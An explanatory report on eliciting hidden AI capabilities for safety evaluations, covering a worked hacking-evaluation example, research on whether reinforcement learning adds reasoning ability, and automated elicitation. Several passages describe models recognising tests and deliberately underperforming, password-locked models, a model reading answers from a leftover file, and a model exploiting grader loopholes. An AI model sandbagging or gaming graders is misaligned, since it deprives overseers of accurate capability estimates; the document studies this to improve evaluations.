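Gains from elicitation can also be measured in training compute. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer that knows how its scores grow with compute could estimate the score of a model trained with 20 times as much, and treat that as the upper end of what better elicitation might achieve. This avoids adding the same number of points to every test score, which makes little sense when one model scores 10% and another 90%. However, the 5- to 20-fold range may not hold for reasoning models, and some tasks will fall outside it.

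### An invented evaluation, from first score to reported range

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a new model on 60 hacking tasks, and its framework requires stricter safeguards at a success rate of 50%. The developer assumes the attacker is a criminal group that can access the model over the internet but can't get the weights, and that would use up to 80 million tokens on a task. It assigns 20 tasks to the development set and 40 to the test set, and runs each task five times.

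On the development set, the first score is 22%. Of the 78 failed runs, 12 are refusals, 9 contain malformed tool calls and 14 hit the token limit. The other 43 end in abandoned or mistaken approaches. The team then works through the causes:

| Set-up | Development score |
| --- | --- |
| First run, with 2 million tokens | 22% |
| Refusals removed, and tool errors reported to the model | 31% |
| Limit raised to 20 million tokens | 41% |
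| Best of eight prompts added | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations instead of the new prompt | 42% |

Prompting and fine-tuning work in different ways, so it's mildly reassuring that their results are so close. The team also tries the procedure on a password-locked copy of its previous model and reaches 33%, compared with 35% when the password is given. It then fixes the settings and writes down the scoring rules before using the test set.

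The model succeeds in 76 of the 200 test runs, or 38%. Reviewers find that a server crash spoiled six of the failed runs, and three of those succeed when the team repeats them. They also find five successes in which the model read the answer from a leftover file. The team deletes the file and repeats those runs, and two succeed. The total is 76 + 3 − 5 + 2 = 76, so the score is still 38%. If the reviewers had read only the failures, they would have reported 39.5%.

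Five runs at one task tend to have the same result, so the 200 runs aren't independent. The success rates of the 40 tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, which gives a standard error of 40/√40, or 6.3 points, and a 95% interval of about 26% to 50%. If the runs were independent, the interval would be about 7 points either way.

The team next considers the attacker's budget. The test score was 30% with 5 million tokens, 34% with 10 million and 38% with 20 million. If it keeps rising by 4 points per doubling, it will reach 46% at 80 million. For nine earlier models, outsiders later beat the developer's score at the same token budget by 1 to 14 points, with a median of 6. Adding the median gap gives 52%, and adding the largest gives 60%.

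The developer reports a measured score of 38%, with an interval of 26% to 50%, and estimates that the criminal group could reach 46% to 60% before the next evaluation. Sampling error adds at least 12 points of uncertainty either way. The developer can neither confirm nor rule out that the model meets the 50% threshold, so it applies the stricter safeguards. Runs with 80 million tokens would replace the extrapolation with a measurement, and more tasks would reduce the sampling error. The developer would still need a margin to cover methods that nobody has tried yet.

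## Whether better methods will close the gap

Better elicitation would let a developer use a smaller safety margin, but that margin covers only one of the three gaps.

The gap between default use and the best known method is already narrowing on ordinary reasoning tasks, because developers now train models to reason without being asked. The difference between a model's scores with and without written reasoning could narrow when a new model such as GPT-6 Astra can link more facts without writing out the steps, or widen when someone finds a better use for a long chain of thought.

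The margin has to cover the gap between what a careful evaluator can elicit from a model and what a later user can. This gap will close if evaluators find new elicitation methods before users do, or if there are few left to find. How many are left depends partly on where the model's reasoning ability comes from.

### Does reasoning training reveal ability or add it?

If a model can already reason well before its developer trains it to, elicitation has a fixed target, and methods that use little compute might reach it. If reinforcement learning instead adds new ability, even perfect elicitation of the current model can't show what a later user could train it to do.

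Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how many mathematics, programming and visual problems models could solve within k attempts (pass@k) before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

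Training can raise a model's score with one attempt while lowering its score with many. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, so it scores 5% with one attempt and 99.9% with 128. Training raises its success rate to 90% on 70 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 30. The model now scores 63% with one attempt but cannot exceed 70%, however many attempts it gets.

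Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly every competition problem that the trained model solved. They then checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, using a measure called perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the solution. Perplexity is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more common. This check covered only two problems, so the comparison of solved problems is the stronger evidence.

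Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, but they weren't very hard for it, since it got 23.5% of single attempts right.

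### The case that training adds ability

One objection to pass@k is that it counts right answers reached through bad reasoning, which become more likely with more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

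They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In GRPO, with σ as the standard deviation of the scores, the average advantages are:

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If p is 10%, α is 90% and β is 20%, these come to about 1.42 and −0.16, so training favours sound reasoning even though the grader checks only the answer. However, the result assumes that each group contains both successes and failures, so it can't explain how a model would learn to solve a problem that it always fails.

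Luck also can't fully explain what Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, with some manual checks. If the grading model wrongly rejected some of the base model's less orderly solutions, the results would exaggerate the benefit of training.

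A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it solves falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

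Some problems may appear newly solvable because of chance rather than learning. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. After those failures, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts, even with no training in between. The net gain from training on the hardest problems is harder to attribute to chance.

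Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles, which a model learned to solve through training that gave partial credit, are the clearest case of added ability, because the researchers had invented the programming language and the model can't have seen it before. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, the researchers found that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a ball's path would repeat.

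Longer training may help too. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more tries. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early gain came from better formatting. But after progress had apparently stopped, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking.

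### Agents that use tools

An agent can do things with a series of tool calls that it can't do by answering repeatedly from memory. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each one. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained one copy on 200 demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the task allowed them:

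| Task | Base model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Problems gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the numbers are too small to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than training on demonstrations for the dependent searches. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine of these problems that the demonstration-trained version missed, and the reverse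 happened only once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the question, because the base models studied by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones.

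### When training adds something

Small models trained from scratch can help explain the disagreement, because researchers know exactly what data the models were trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

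On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the single-attempt score but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard. The strict marking rules out lucky answers as an explanation for this pattern.

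The model also needed some familiarity with the subject matter. When the same kind of arithmetic appeared in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data. With 1%, it worked even on the longest problems.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew. They used two types of problem in an invented number system, one easier to solve by working forwards and the other by working backwards. After reinforcement learning, models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% on longer problems, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. No new strategy appeared, though the runs were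 fairly short and included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Training seems able to teach models to combine skills they already have. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and build expressions with structures they hadn't met in training. However, practising the skills separately may not be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models also needed tasks that required using the skills together.

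On balance, this work suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable on familiar problems, and can add ability on problems that the model narrowly fails to solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar emerging consensus but describes the debate as unresolved. Nearly all the evidence comes from small or medium-sized models on tasks with checkable answers.

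The problems just beyond a model's reach therefore matter most to an evaluator. A user with the weights might train the model to solve them with modest effort, and no prompt would have revealed that possibility. Models may also have a lot of existing ability still to recover. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and every trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Some of that difference may come from lucky answers, but the rest is ability that current training fails to make reliable and that later users could find ways to exploit.

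### Eliciting reasoning with little or no training

Small datasets can have large effects on reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues (2025) used about 800 solutions and argued that a model with enough mathematical knowledge needs only a few good examples of how to use it.

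A thousand examples can't contain all the mathematics these models used, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge. But the examples could have taught them new ways to reason. A Google reasoning model wrote the solutions for *s1*, and Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's reasoning expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

Better sampling avoids this complication because the weights stay the same. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) cites work by Karan and Du (2025) in which extra sampling alone raised a base model to the single-attempt performance of its trained version. The base model had no teacher, so it must already have been able to produce the solutions.

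The results for activation steering conflict. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models by steering about 12% of the tokens. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* recovered only a small fraction of the gain from reinforcement learning when it injected a signal linked to that training into a base model. Steering also failed to recover the hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*. Evaluators can try steering, but if it fails to elicit a capability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

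NeuReasoner tests whether prompting can replace trained reasoning outside mathematics and programming. At each step, the model chooses two specialised prompts. One directs its attention to an aspect of the question, such as its wording or logic, and the other gives it a task, such as breaking the problem down or checking an answer. The model answers the two prompts separately, reads both results, and either starts another step or gives its final answer.

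Javadov and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. They compared it with both thinking modes on seven experiments from cognitive psychology, scored so that random choices get 0 and people get 1. The average scores were:

| Condition | 8B model | 14B model | 32B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | −0.41 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Thinking on | 1.03 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
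| NeuReasoner, thinking off | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.82 |

The averages are noisy, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.8, and the results differ substantially by task. NeuReasoner matched or beat thinking mode at estimating probabilities and learning from rewards. Thinking mode did better on two tasks that involve decisions under uncertainty. In the Restless Bandit, the player chooses between options whose payoffs change over time. In the Balloon Analog Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns more money but may burst it.

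NeuReasoner improved the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the Restless Bandit from 0.38 to 0.86 but barely changed its balloon score. This may be because the method organises the reasoning within a single decision, while both tasks require the player to adjust over many decisions. This is speculation, but it would be worth testing because long agent tasks also require such adjustment.

NeuReasoner also made 11 to 39 model calls per decision. When Javadov and colleagues gave majority voting and repeated revision the same number of calls, these simpler methods usually did worse, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

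However, the experiment can't show that the ability existed before reasoning training, because Qwen3's two modes share weights that had already gone through that training. The model may have learned to reason in thinking mode and kept some of that ability when the mode was off. NeuReasoner roughly matched thinking mode in mathematics and programming, but the version used for those tests could run Python code, so those results are also weaker evidence than they seem.

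### What happened to earlier methods

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed prompting, tools, agent harnesses, ways of choosing between answers, and fine-tuning on new data. For each method, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

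Each estimate came from a benchmark on which the method worked well, and several methods may fix the same mistakes, so an evaluator can't assume that combining three methods will give 125 times the effective compute. The survey still showed that a user with little money could greatly improve a finished model.

Developers have since built many of these methods into their reasoning models and coding agents. In a 2024 study, METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised an agent's score by 26 points. METR's own work on prompts and tools added 8 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

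This record supports optimism about closing the gap between default use and the best known method, because techniques that once required an expert become default settings that every evaluator gets automatically. It is weaker evidence that the gap between evaluators and later users will close. In 2022 an evaluator could miss a large gain by leaving out "Let's think step by step". By 2026 new ways to underestimate a model had replaced that one, and the memory settings of a harness could lower GPT-6 Astra's score by even more points.

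### Automating the search

AI systems can search for better methods themselves. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) had a model propose prompts, see their scores, and propose more. The best prompts it found beat human-written ones by up to 8% on school-level mathematics. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own harness while the underlying model's weights stayed fixed. The agent's score on a software-repair benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

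Automation could help evaluators most with the slow work of reading failures, proposing a fix and rerunning the task. An overnight search can try hundreds of ideas, including some that a small team would never have time for.

Anthropic's automated researchers, which the company described in August 2026, are a useful analogy for automated elicitation but not direct evidence about it, because they worked on alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. Both tasks involve proposing a change, testing it and using the result to choose the next one. But an evaluator can't see how much hidden ability remains, whereas a researcher fixing a known bad behaviour can see whether it has gone. An automated search for hidden abilities may therefore stop below the model's true limit, as a human search can.

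Automated search also needs a score that is hard to exploit. An agent that tries thousands of harnesses against a flawed grader will probably find loopholes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks. Separate test tasks can expose a harness that works only on the development tasks, but not one that exploits a flaw present in every task.

Later users will have these tools too. If a developer runs an automated search for a week and an attacker can run a better one for the next year, automation could widen the gap.

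### Why the gap may stay open

A new method usually raises the best obtainable score as well as the evaluator's score. If evaluators and skilled users both gain 15 points, the gap stays the same. It closes only if new methods stop appearing or evaluators adopt them sooner than users do. Evaluators can start testing a model before its release, but there are far more users, and they have much more time.

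Longer tasks make the search more expensive. At AISI's price of about $10 per run, testing 20 set-ups on 40 tasks with five runs each would cost $40,000. If tasks ten times as long need five to ten times as many tokens, the same comparison would cost $200,000 to $400,000. Time may be a tighter limit than money. One attempt on *MirrorCode* can take seven days, so an evaluator who adjusts the harness after each round would get only four rounds in a month.

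Good demonstrations also become scarcer as models improve. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, only training on a stronger model's reasoning clearly expanded the set of problems a model could solve, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to train on. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it depends on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this dependence as a fundamental limit and proposes learning from demonstrations on other tasks, which again requires experts.

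Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in 2025, the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations and lower their performance to resemble a weaker model. A model that recognises a test may still try just as hard, or even harder.

But the effect could be large. Suppose a model could solve 60% of tasks but deliberately failed whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised a random 20.6% of its runs as tests, its measured score would be about 48%. Repeating each task would reveal the missing ability, because the model wouldn't recognise every attempt as a test. Repetition wouldn't help if the model recognised the same tasks every time.

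More thorough elicitation could make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because a prompt that offers unlimited attempts at an unusual hacking challenge looks little like an ordinary request. Fine-tuning may overcome this problem, as it did in the auditing game, but that game used password-locked models, whose capabilities may be unusually easy to elicit. Taylor and colleagues also note that developers could accidentally train a model to underperform, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

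### Why old evaluations look worse as methods improve

Better elicitation methods can make evaluators' past results look less accurate even as their current evaluations improve. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests model A in 2026 and reports a score of 40%. In 2027, a new method raises the same model's score to 58%, so the old evaluation was at least 18 points too low. The developer uses the new method from the start on model B and reports 65%. By 2028, users have got B to 70%, 5 points above the reported score.

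The second evaluation was better than the first, since it missed 5 points instead of 18. But in 2027 the only visible change would have been an 18-point error in the developer's record. Someone who concluded from this that evaluations were getting worse would have been wrong, because the error came from the first evaluation and had only just been discovered.

The gaps for recent models will look small even if evaluators' methods haven't improved, because users have had less time to improve on the evaluation results. A fair comparison would measure every model's gap at the same interval after release, with the same token budget. It should also account for users' effort, because popular models attract more attempts than obscure ones.

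### What would settle the question

Several measurements would help distinguish a closing gap from a lasting one:

| Measurement | Result if the gap is closing | Result if it is lasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score outsiders reach within a year, minus the evaluator's score | Smaller for each new generation of models | Level or growing |
| Independent teams using different methods on the same weights | Similar best scores | One team often far ahead |
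| Modest extra training on tasks that failed hundreds of times | Few new successes | Many new successes |
| Automated search on models with a known hidden ability | Recovers nearly all of it, including on new tasks | Stops early, or gains points by cheating |
| Scores when a model does and doesn't recognise the test | About the same | Lower when it does |

The third measurement bears directly on whether training reveals ability or adds it. If a short run of reinforcement learning often turned hundreds of failures into regular successes, evaluators would have to treat the tasks just beyond a model's reach as potentially dangerous. If it rarely did, many failed attempts would be more reassuring than they are now, at least for tasks with a reliable checker.

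Retesting old models with newer methods is the most direct test, but it takes at least a year for each generation and requires access to those models. Developers that retire a model could keep its weights available to approved testers, along with the original tasks and harness. Without that access, a later team can only compare its score for a new model with someone else's score for an old one, so it can't tell whether the model or the method improved.
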